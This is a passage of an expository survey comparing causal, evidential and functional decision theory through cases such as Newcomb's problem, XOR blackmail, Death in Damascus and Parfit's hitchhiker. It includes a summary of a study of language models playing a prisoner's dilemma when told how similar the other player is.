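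Yudkowsky argued that causal decision theorists use such a graph for everyone except themselves. In his example, Bob has watched the predictor succeed in a thousand games. When Bob sees another player take one box, he confidently predicts that the box will contain the million. But when his own turn comes, he evaluates his options assuming that his choice has no connection with the contents. Yudkowsky asked why Bob should regard himself as a special case.

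A causal theorist can fairly reply that Bob can use the same graph to predict his own winnings, and that he will predict $1,000. He removes the connection only to work out what an act would cause, and he would do the same when advising another player. Bob therefore models himself and other players in the same way, but this leaves open whether advice should be based on the graph with or without the connection.

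In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent works out how good the world would be, in expectation, given each possible output of the computation she is carrying out, and then produces the best one. Yudkowsky presented TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality, which leads agents who are similar enough to cooperate even if they play only once. FDT, which he and Soares published seven years later, keeps the central idea and states it as a modification of CDT.

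### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation that TDT represented with its extra node. In their example, two working calculators both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if the calculators differ in design. The two must agree unless an error occurs, such as a cosmic ray striking a circuit. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function, though it is harder to say what makes two processes count as computing the same function.

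This relation differs from having a common cause. Most calculators on Earth share some history, but if humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. It also differs from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

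Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe who writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the display, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to represent the agent, perhaps with a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation. If the representation is perfect and the agent is deterministic, the forecast and the choice must match, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. A less accurate representation weakens this connection but doesn't remove it. On this view, the predictor contains a kind of twin of the agent, so one explanation can cover both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a twin.

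### Changing the function's output instead of the act

CDT and FDT can now appear side by side. P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for the graph in her model of the world, x for what she has observed, and V for the utility of the outcome. E is the expected value:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

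CDT and FDT both use Pearl's do operator, but they apply it to different variables. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function, which changes her act and everything else that depends on that output. Observations also play a different role in FDT, where they determine which variable the agent sets. This makes no difference in the standard Newcomb problem, where she observes nothing about the forecast before she chooses.

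The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the second equation, but with different meanings. On the left it is the act the agent chooses, while inside the do operator it names a variable in her model that stands for whatever the procedure will output. She can include this variable without knowing its value, just as she can include one for 6288 + 1048 before doing the sum. The self-reference leads to no paradox, and Yudkowsky and Soares support this by citing a 1938 theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

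Constructing the graph is a bigger difficulty. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for the non-causal arrows that FDT also needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In their examples, they assume that the agent already has an accurate graph.

Fiona is their example of an agent who follows the theory exactly. Her graph for Newcomb's problem is like the causal theorist's, except that the output of her decision function replaces her predisposition, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, she reasons as follows.

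1. She sets the output to one-boxing. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the probability that the box is full becomes 0.99. Her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
2. She sets the output to two-boxing. Her act becomes two-boxing, and the probability that the box is full becomes 0.01. Her expected winnings are 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
3. She compares the two figures and outputs one-boxing.

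A follower of CDT changes only the act, so her calculation doesn't use the arrow from the function to the prediction, and she two-boxes.

Fiona's figures are the same as EDT's, but she calculates them differently. A follower of EDT conditions on her act and lets every correlated fact vary with it, whatever the reason for the correlation. Fiona lets a fact vary only if it depends on the output of her function. In Newcomb's problem, the only relevant correlated fact does depend on that output, so the two methods agree. Unlike EDT's formula, Fiona's method also works if she is certain of her choice in advance.

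An obvious objection is that Fiona can work out that she will one-box, so she is 99% sure that the million is in front of her and might as well take the other $1,000 too. But when she considers taking both boxes, she considers a world in which her function outputs two-boxing, and in that world the predictor has probably not left the million. She does not believe that a signal travels back in time, but she refuses to imagine her act changing while the function that produces it and the prediction that tracks it stay the same. She is therefore comparing her actual situation with one in which her function gives a different output, and if the function is fixed, this is a counterpossible.

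### A rival notion of dominance

Two-boxers can repeat their original argument that, whatever the predictor did, Fiona gets $1,000 less by taking only one box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes her act while holding fixed the behaviour of her decision function. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336.

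Proponents of FDT propose a different definition of dominance. One output dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse while all the relevant subjunctive dependencies stay in place. For exact twins, this leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction must still depend on the choice, so switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. An agent that follows FDT never chooses an act that is dominated in this sense.

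A causal theorist has no reason to accept this argument. He holds the contents of the box fixed because the agent cannot influence them, but the new sense of dominance allows them to change. He will accept the new comparison only if he already agrees that the agent should treat the prediction as depending on her choice, which he denies. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede this, saying that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so no such notion can serve as a neutral test. Their point also weakens the two-boxer's argument, since he can no longer present dominance as a principle that everyone accepts and one-boxers violate.

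Yudkowsky and Soares would rather judge theories by how much utility their followers obtain. This brings back the argument from riches. The usual reply, that an eccentric predictor is rewarding irrationality, sounds less natural here because there is no such predictor, and twins who cooperate get rich from each other's cooperation. Two-boxers can still say that the opportunities were unequal, because only a player whose twin cooperates had a chance of the million.

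Yudkowsky's 2010 paper contains an argument that doesn't depend on dominance or on which agents end up richer. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box 63 of the last 100 times, and a causal agent doesn't yet know what she will do. She takes the probability of a full box to be 0.63. Now add a third button, which takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. She calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so she presses the button. But the predictor nearly always leaves the box empty for people who take both, so she will almost certainly lose her $100.

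The mistake comes from using a probability that she would abandon as soon as she learned of her own choice. Yudkowsky grants that a causal agent who already knows what she will do avoids this mistake, and a causal theorist can require her to consider the evidence about her own choice before she acts. She will then expect an empty box, decline the bet and still take both boxes. The argument shows that CDT needs an added rule about self-knowledge, but it gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

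### When the other player is only probably a twin

Real opponents are rarely exact copies. FDT can still apply when the agent is unsure whether the other player is running her function. Yudkowsky represents this uncertainty with a "gating variable", which determines which of several computations the other player carries out.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with smaller and more even payoffs. A player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. With probability s, the other player runs the same function as the agent and makes the same choice. Otherwise she decides independently and cooperates with probability c. A follower of FDT lets the other player's choice vary with her own only in the first case:

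U(cooperate) = 3s + (1 − s) × 3c

U(defect) = 1s + (1 − s) × (5c + 1(1 − c)) = s + (1 − s)(1 + 4c)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2s − (1 − s)(1 + c). Each term has a simple meaning. If the other player is a twin, cooperating gains 2, the difference between 3 and 1. If she is independent, cooperating costs 1 when she defects and 2 when she cooperates, which averages out at 1 + c. The agent should therefore cooperate if

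s > (1 + c)/(3 + c)

The threshold is one third if independent players always defect (c = 0) and rises to one half if they always cooperate (c = 1). It rises because a friendly stranger is more profitable to exploit. With s at 0.4, the agent cooperates in one population and defects in another:

| s = 0.4 | Independent players cooperate 20% of the time | Independent players cooperate 80% of the time |
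|---|---|---|
| Threshold for s | 0.375 | 0.474 |
| Value of cooperating | 1.56 | 2.64 |
| Value of defecting | 1.48 | 2.92 |

The payoffs matter at least as much. In the million-dollar game, cooperating gains $999,000 against a twin and costs $1,000 against an independent player, so the agent should cooperate if s is above 0.001. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating gains 1 against a twin and loses 1 against an independent player, whether that player cooperates or defects, so the threshold for s is one half for every value of c. An agent who follows CDT defects at every value of s, because she treats the other player's probability of cooperating as fixed.

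The example treats similarity as all or nothing, but two people might share only part of their reasoning. For a predictor with a good but imperfect model, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and gives it a probability of error. He admits that this is "somewhat ad-hoc", because such graphs suit physical mechanisms better than uncertain relations between pieces of mathematics.

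### How could anyone estimate the similarity?

The most obvious evidence about s, a record of past agreement, can be badly misleading. Suppose two people each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. They will make the same choice in 82% of their games (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but s is zero, and a follower of FDT who knew this would defect. The agent needs to know whether the other player's choice would have been different if her own reasoning had come out differently, and she cannot learn that from a count of matching choices alone. Knowing how the other player reasons, especially about this kind of problem, would help more.

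Critics can fairly object that two people who think alike are rarely twins in the required sense. Friends may share a language, an education and a sense of humour and still disagree about whether to defect against each other. Nozick found that his friends and students divided about evenly over Newcomb's problem, and specialists who know the same arguments also disagree. If the other player follows CDT, she will defect however closely she resembles the agent in everything else, so their general resemblance provides almost no evidence about s.

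Some differences, however, should not matter. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that runs a million simulations of Andy in rooms of various colours, none of them green like his actual room, and finds that 999 in every 1,000 take one box. It can then forecast with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will one-box. Unless Andy knows that green marks the real room, the colour gives him no reason to choose differently. Two people therefore need to be alike only in whatever determines their choice. This is a much weaker requirement than being copies, but it is still hard to check in humans. FDT will therefore seldom give people reason to cooperate with strangers when payoffs are even and s has to exceed one third or one half, though a modest suspicion of similarity is enough when the stakes are as lopsided as in the million-dollar game.

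### Language models told that they are alike

AI agents are a more practical case, because many of them run on the same underlying model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when given a similarity score. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points, and told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own and that this agent had the same information. They varied the score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten responses for each setting. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5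 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its responses, and then fell back to zero. GPT-4o mixed the two choices throughout and cooperated only slowly more as the score rose.

The researchers also told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when told they came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised such scores as noise, but at a score of 100% one of them still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. When Kundu and colleagues computed real scores from benchmark tests, the models almost always defected if the score measured agreement on a very hard exam, and mostly cooperated if it measured agreement on moral or personality questions. There is evidently no settled way to measure s, even for programs whose answers are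 easy to collect in large numbers.

These results describe how some models behave and cannot show how a rational agent ought to behave. The fact that most people one-box does not refute CDT, and neither do cooperative models, which may have picked up the relevant arguments from their training data. A causal decision theorist who thinks the scores reflect only a correlation will defect even at 100%. The results do not favour FDT over EDT either, since both recommend cooperating with a sufficiently similar player. The models appealed to superrationality more often in their written reasoning as the score rose, but a model that applies this reasoning to coin tosses has misjudged the evidence by the standards of either theory. Kundu and colleagues likewise say that their work is unlikely to settle the normative question.

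## Cases that set functional decision theory apart from both rivals

FDT and EDT recommend the same choices in Newcomb's problem and in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, so defenders of FDT use other cases to show that the two theories differ. They also use these cases to show that CDT goes wrong even where intuitions about Newcomb's problem play no part. In each of the three cases below, FDT agrees with one of its rivals, but neither rival agrees with it in all three.

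| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | No stable advice | Stay |

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion case, which Skyrms published in 1980, an agent is deciding whether to smoke in a world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes its carriers love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, while only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

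A follower of CDT smokes, because she enjoys it and it has no effect on her health. A follower of EDT seems bound to refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. In the simplest model, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The value of smoking is then 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and the value of refraining is $990,000. EDT assigns the same values to two-boxing and one-boxing, respectively, in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Gibbard and Harper had noticed that replacing a predisposition to two-box with the lesion, and the empty box with cancer, turns Newcomb's problem into this one. They concluded that a consistent agent must either one-box and refrain or two-box and smoke.

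Most people think it absurd to give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid learning that one has an arterial lesion. If the smoking lesion problem really is like Newcomb's problem, then one-boxing is absurd too, and two-boxers have used the lesion problem to argue this.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT treats the problems differently if the agent can commit herself early enough. Someone offers a follower of CDT a contract that commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. She signs, since signing makes the million much more likely. She turns down a second contract, which would commit her to not smoking and take effect before any cancer spreads, because it would not improve her chances of survival. The problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to a decision.

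Fiona, who follows FDT, one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem. According to FDT, the cases differ because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. Fiona's graph for the lesion problem therefore has no arrow from the output of her decision function to cancer, so her risk of cancer stays the same when she imagines a different output.

The full calculation is more awkward because the lesion changes what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares give her two possible utility functions, one on which smoking is worth $1,000 and one on which it is worth −$1, and stipulate that she cannot tell which is hers. Each comes with its own decision function. Fiona in fact has the first, so she sets the output of the function that goes with it, but as far as she knows, this function controls her act only with probability *p*, her probability of having the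 lesion. Smoking therefore comes out ahead by *p* × $1,000. (The model assumes that the lesion works through her desires. Neal has described a variant in which it affects her decision rule instead.)

Some traits are hard to classify as more like lesions or more like predictors. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) discuss Andy Egan's example of a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she very much wants to live and is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If psychopathy is a fixed feature of her brain that influences her choices, it resembles the lesion. Soares and Levinstein prefer to treat being a psychopath as partly a matter of how one would choose in such situations. Her decision function then helps determine whether she is a psychopath, so she should not press. They acknowledge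 that the case can be modelled in other ways. FDT's verdict therefore depends on a prior judgement about what psychopathy is, which the theory does not supply.

### Eells's tickle defence

Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT in the early 1980s, denied that an agent following EDT would refrain from smoking. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices this desire, the "tickle", already has the evidence about her arteries that smoking would have given her.

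Suppose her craving makes her 90% confident that she has the lesion. Her chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, whether she smokes or not. Refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

The defence fails if the agent cannot observe her own desires, so Yudkowsky and Soares had to stipulate that Fiona cannot tell which utility function she has. Eells objected that this makes the problem contrived, and they agree. They also think it is unfair to EDT. If the agent lives among followers of EDT who all refrain from smoking, smoking is not correlated with the lesion in her population, and her belief in a correlation is false. For the belief to be true, she must live among people who decide differently from her and not know that she differs from them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers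 abandon it. Little of their argument against EDT can therefore rest on it, and it is odd that their abstract lists it among the cases where FDT obtains more utility than EDT.

The tickle defence may also support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes its general idea as breaking the correlation between states and acts through introspection. If sophisticated agents can do this in Newcomb's problem too, they will take both boxes, and EDT will agree with CDT. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Lewis and Skyrms argued in the early 1980s that the attempt fails. Huttegger thinks that it succeeds given a better model of deliberation. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also one-box has to accept the defence in the smoking case but reject it in Newcomb's problem. She can say that knowing her desires tells her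 all that her choice could reveal about the lesion, whereas the predictor anticipates the conclusion of her reasoning, which she does not know until she reaches it.

### Correlations that introspection does not remove

Yudkowsky and Soares still think the smoking lesion points to a real fault in EDT: an agent who evaluates acts by conditioning on them cannot disregard a correlation between her act and the world. They illustrate it with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes the agent's brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. She then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, so under EDT it is worth about −$900 and she should take the $1.

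An evidentialist can ask why a rational agent would have expected to take the $1. If she had expected to take the $100, taking the $1 would have been the bad sign, and under EDT she should have taken the $100. Either expectation confirms itself, so the example shows that a foolish expectation can persist under EDT, but it does not explain how a sensible person would come to have one.

XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, does not depend on any such expectation. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then receives a letter from a greedy but truthful predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He says that he has written to her if and only if exactly one of the following holds:

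- the house is sound, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay.

"XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "exactly one of the two". The predictor makes no threat, which distinguishes this case from ordinary blackmail. To keep the arithmetic simple, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that he never makes a mistake. There are four possibilities:

| | She would pay if she got the letter | She would refuse if she got the letter |
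|---|---|---|
| House is sound | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| House has termites | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

A follower of EDT who has received the letter considers only the two cells in which it arrives. She chooses to pay because if she pays, the house is certainly sound and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, it certainly has termites and she loses $1,000,000.

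A follower of CDT refuses. The termites are either there or not, and paying would cost her $1,000 without removing any.

FDT also recommends refusing. MIRI's *New paper*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, works through the losses in each branch. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A policy is a rule for what to do on each observation, and here the relevant policies are to pay or to refuse if the letter comes:

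Expected loss from paying = 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*)

Expected loss from refusing = 1,000,000*t*

The policy of paying costs an average of $1,000(1 − *t*) more than the policy of refusing. If one house in ten has termites (*t* = 0.1), an agent who would pay loses $100,900 on average, and one who would refuse loses $100,000. The agent's policy affects when the predictor writes to her, but not how often her house has termites.

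Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has refused and found termites. The follower of CDT says she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, so she imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. Fiona says the letter would never have come. Soares and Levinstein give a less careful version of Fiona's reasoning, in which she considers losing both the $1,000,000 and the $1,000. The table has no cell for that outcome, since nobody who would pay receives a letter when she has termites. MIRI's calculation reaches the same verdict without considering that outcome.

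### What an evidentialist can say about the letter

The tickle defence does not help EDT here. After the letter arrives, paying is evidence of a sound house because of the predictor's rule for sending letters, and this connection holds even if the agent knows her own desires perfectly. Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement, that an act should still look best on the assumption that one has decided on it, does not help either, since a follower of EDT who is sure she will pay still prefers to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, in which case she cannot evaluate it at all. They cite Joyce's complaint that a theory needing this kind of help cannot claim to be the correct account of rational choice.

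An evidentialist can defend paying by comparing people who have the letter. Those who pay have sound houses and are $999,000 better off than those who refuse. If one-boxers' greater wealth counts in favour of one-boxing, perhaps this difference should count in favour of paying. But the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when theirs are infested. Among everyone who hears the rumour, termites are equally common in both groups, and the payers end up poorer on average. A one-boxer who appeals to the average winnings of all choosers in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to leave out most of the people in this one.

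A better defence is to change when the agent applies EDT. Before any letter arrives, her policy gives her no evidence about termites, so EDT ranks refusing above paying. With *t* at 0.1, she would pay up to $900 to stop the predictor from sending letters. She changes her mind only after she updates on the letter. An evidentialist can therefore still value acts as news, but have the agent choose her policy from her prior and stick to it. This gives the same answer as FDT in XOR blackmail, so the case counts against EDT as usually applied rather than against every theory that uses evidential probabilities.

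### Death in Damascus

The remaining case, from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, is difficult for CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because his appointment book already listed their meeting in Aleppo.

In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, Death predicts people's movements perfectly and writes his appointments in advance. The agent can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. She values survival at $1,000,000, and she survives only if she and Death are in different cities:

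| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

A follower of EDT expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, and she stays. Fiona also stays, because Death's book contains a forecast of her decision function's output, and when she imagines that output changing, she imagines the forecast changing too.

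Under CDT, the agent has to hold Death's location fixed. Let *d* be her probability that he will be in Damascus:

U(stay) = 1,000,000(1 − *d*)

U(flee) = 1,000,000*d* − 1,000

She also knows that Death has predicted her choice correctly, so *d* must equal her probability of staying. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying has an expected utility of $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she has a strong reason to flee. But if this makes her 90% confident that she will flee, the figures become $900,000 for staying and $99,000 for fleeing, and she has a strong reason to stay. Being confident that she will do one thing gives her a reason to do the other. Gibbard and Harper called such cases unstable.

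The two expected utilities are equal when

1,000,000(1 − *d*) = 1,000,000*d* − 1,000

so 2,000,000*d* = 1,001,000 and *d* = 0.5005. At this point she thinks it 50.05% likely that she will stay and 49.95% likely that she will flee. Staying is slightly more probable because Death has to be a little more likely to be in Damascus before escaping from there is worth $1,000. Each option then appears to be worth $499,500, even though she is certain to die.

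### Thinking until the advice settles

Several causal decision theorists believe that the instability comes from stopping deliberation too soon. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, separates evaluating an act from choosing it. An agent should always evaluate her options by her current probabilities, but she should act on the results only if those probabilities reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. A blackjack player can work out the odds without looking at her face-down card, but she would be foolish to bet on them when she is free to look.

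In unstable cases, the result of her own calculation is part of this evidence. If she finds that fleeing looks better, she becomes more likely to flee, which is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so she has to calculate again. If she adjusts her confidence gradually, she eventually reaches an equilibrium, where calculating again changes nothing. In Death in Damascus, the equilibrium is at 50.05%.

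Joyce developed the reply against Egan's Murder Lesion, published in 2007. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake, so that they always miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. Hitting has a utility of 10, missing −30, and holding fire 0. At a 20% probability of having the lesion, shooting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Egan concluded that the agent should shoot according to CDT, although her shooting would be evidence that she will miss. Joyce replies that if the agent is inclined to shoot, she should raise her estimate of the probability that she has the lesion. At 25%, shooting and holding fire both have an expected utility of zero, and she should be indifferent.

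Philosophers who accept this picture of deliberation disagree about what it implies an agent should do. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius (2008) both build on a model by Skyrms. As Soares and Levinstein explain, Arntzenius holds that the equilibrium determines only what the agent should believe she will do, while Joyce permits her to perform any act still under consideration at equilibrium. Joyce also accepts that she can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret, which Arntzenius denies. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's approach miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

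Others doubt that CDT needs repairing. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, defends an "unadorned" version and calls instability fascinating but "not a source of difficulty". Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if the agent's options are intentions.

Joyce's account explains why a follower of CDT need not run back and forth between the cities, but it is less successful at explaining why she should ever pay for the camel. Soares and Levinstein assume that she breaks the tie with a mental coin weighted to match her probabilities, so she flees 49.95% of the time. When she flees, she spends $1,000 on a journey she knows will end in her death. She can say that she would have lived if she had stayed, but she knew before leaving that she would be able to say this and that it would do her no good.

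### The offer of a random coin

Arif Ahmed pressed this point in "Dicing with Death" (2014) by adding a third option. A merchant offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. She can use it to choose where she goes, and Death can foresee whether she will use it but not how it will land. An agent who uses the coin survives half the time and one who goes without it always dies, so with the payoffs above, paying the dollar seems plainly right.

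CDT never recommends it. The coin sends her to each city half the time, so its causal expected utility is the average of the other two, minus the price:

U(coin) = ½U(stay) + ½U(flee) − 1 = 499,500 − 1 = $499,499

U(stay) and U(flee) sum to $999,000 whatever *d* is, so at least one of these free options is worth $499,500 or more, which is at least a dollar more than the coin. Thinking for longer doesn't change this, because at the equilibrium both are worth more than the coin.

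EDT and FDT also value the coin at $499,499, but unlike CDT, they value staying at zero and fleeing at −$1,000. A follower of CDT values the coin correctly but rejects it because she evaluates staying as if it gave her nearly an even chance of survival, even though she believes she is certain to die if she stays.

Lu argues in *On Dicing with Death* that the case is incomplete until somebody explains why Death can predict every human choice but not a coin toss. He thinks that once we consider possible explanations, it is no longer clear that buying the coin is right. The complaint has some merit, since Yudkowsky and Soares set the story in a deterministic world, which can't contain a truly random coin. But they could easily fix this by making only the agent's brain deterministic and letting the coin depend on, say, radioactive decay. Her reason for buying it would then be as strong as before.

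Wolfgang Schwarz, himself a friend of CDT, gave a more searching reply in a blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*. If deliberation leaves the agent undecided, something other than deliberation has to break the tie. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how it will break but cannot foresee the coin. Schwarz works out the average results for each combination, with survival worth 10, death worth 0, and a fee of *f* for the coin:

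| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − *f* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *f* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows and EDT does better only in the third, which is Ahmed's case, so randomness by itself does not favour EDT. Ahmed's case is still a counterexample, because a theory of rational choice should give good advice there too.

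Schwarz also argues that CDT does not recommend indecision in that row. If Death can foresee the tie-break, being undecided means certain death, so an undecided agent would think it better to make a firm choice of either city. But once she settles on a city, the other looks better, and once she settles on the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better because it saves the fee. There is therefore no equilibrium, and CDT endorses none of the options. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He suggests imagining that the agent would lose her arms if she used the coin. If she were sure she would use it, she would think that simply going to Aleppo would have given her the same chance of survival and let her keep her arms.

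In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz lists what causal decision theorists might say about such cases. They might say that every option is forbidden, that CDT gives no advice, or that it is indeterminate which options are permitted. They might also add a rule for choosing among states that are not equilibria. Schwarz is unsure which response is best. In the earlier post, he noted that deciding to use the coin ranks highest if one measures each state by its own expected utility. A rule of that kind would give the intuitive answer, but it would add to CDT a principle that recommends one act even though another has a higher causal expected utility.

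The gap between what a follower of CDT believes and how she evaluates her options can also cost her money. The forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a case in which she is offered a side bet along with the choice of city. The bet costs 1 unit and pays 3 if she survives. She gives herself a 50% chance of surviving, so she expects to gain half a unit and accepts. Once she has acted, she treats her act as evidence and is certain she will die, so she accepts half a unit in return for promising to pay 3 if she survives. The two payouts of 3 cancel out, and she loses half a unit whether or not she survives. In response to Yudkowsky's $100 bet in Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist said that the agent should first consider the evidence about her own choice. That response doesn't work here, because at the equilibrium she has already done so. She might still avoid the loss if she foresaw the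 second offer and declined the first.

### A dominated act that pays more

Soares and Levinstein wanted a counterexample that would not depend on how a causal theorist handles instability. In Death on Olympus, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. She values escaping death at $1,000, and if she dies on the mountain she first gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Going to Damascus or Aleppo is free. Her payoffs are:

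| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Death will be wherever she goes, so she gets 500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. Followers of EDT and FDT therefore climb Olympus. But each city is better than Olympus in every column, so CDT never permits climbing, however long she deliberates.

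This covers more versions of CDT than Ahmed's coin does, but it is easier for a two-boxer to answer. He already accepts that an agent should take the dominant act even when a predictor has arranged the payoffs so that she leaves with less money. He can give the same answer in the Olympus case, and if the one-boxers' greater winnings didn't persuade him, a conversation with the gods probably won't. The coin is harder for him to dismiss because neither city dominates it. If Death is in Damascus and the coin sends the agent to Aleppo, she survives, whereas she would have died by staying in Damascus.

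## Choosing after seeing the outcome: Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing whether the predictor has left her the million. If she could see the money, EDT would switch to recommending two-boxing, as CDT does. FDT would still recommend leaving the $1,000. Two thought experiments test whether that advice makes sense.

The first comes from Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers to take her to the city, but only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she is there, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. She has now reached the city. Should she pay?

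Gary Drescher devised the other, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicted that the agent, seeing both boxes full, would leave the small one behind. The agent sees that both are full. Should she leave the $1,000?

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent. In each, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects her to give up $1,000 after getting it. The payoffs match too:

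| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received, $1,000 given up | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Benefit received, $1,000 kept | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Benefit withheld | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is $1,001,000 higher than the figure to its left, and adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which is better. The last row assumes that an agent who finds the large box empty takes the small one, a choice that a hitchhiker left in the desert doesn't have.

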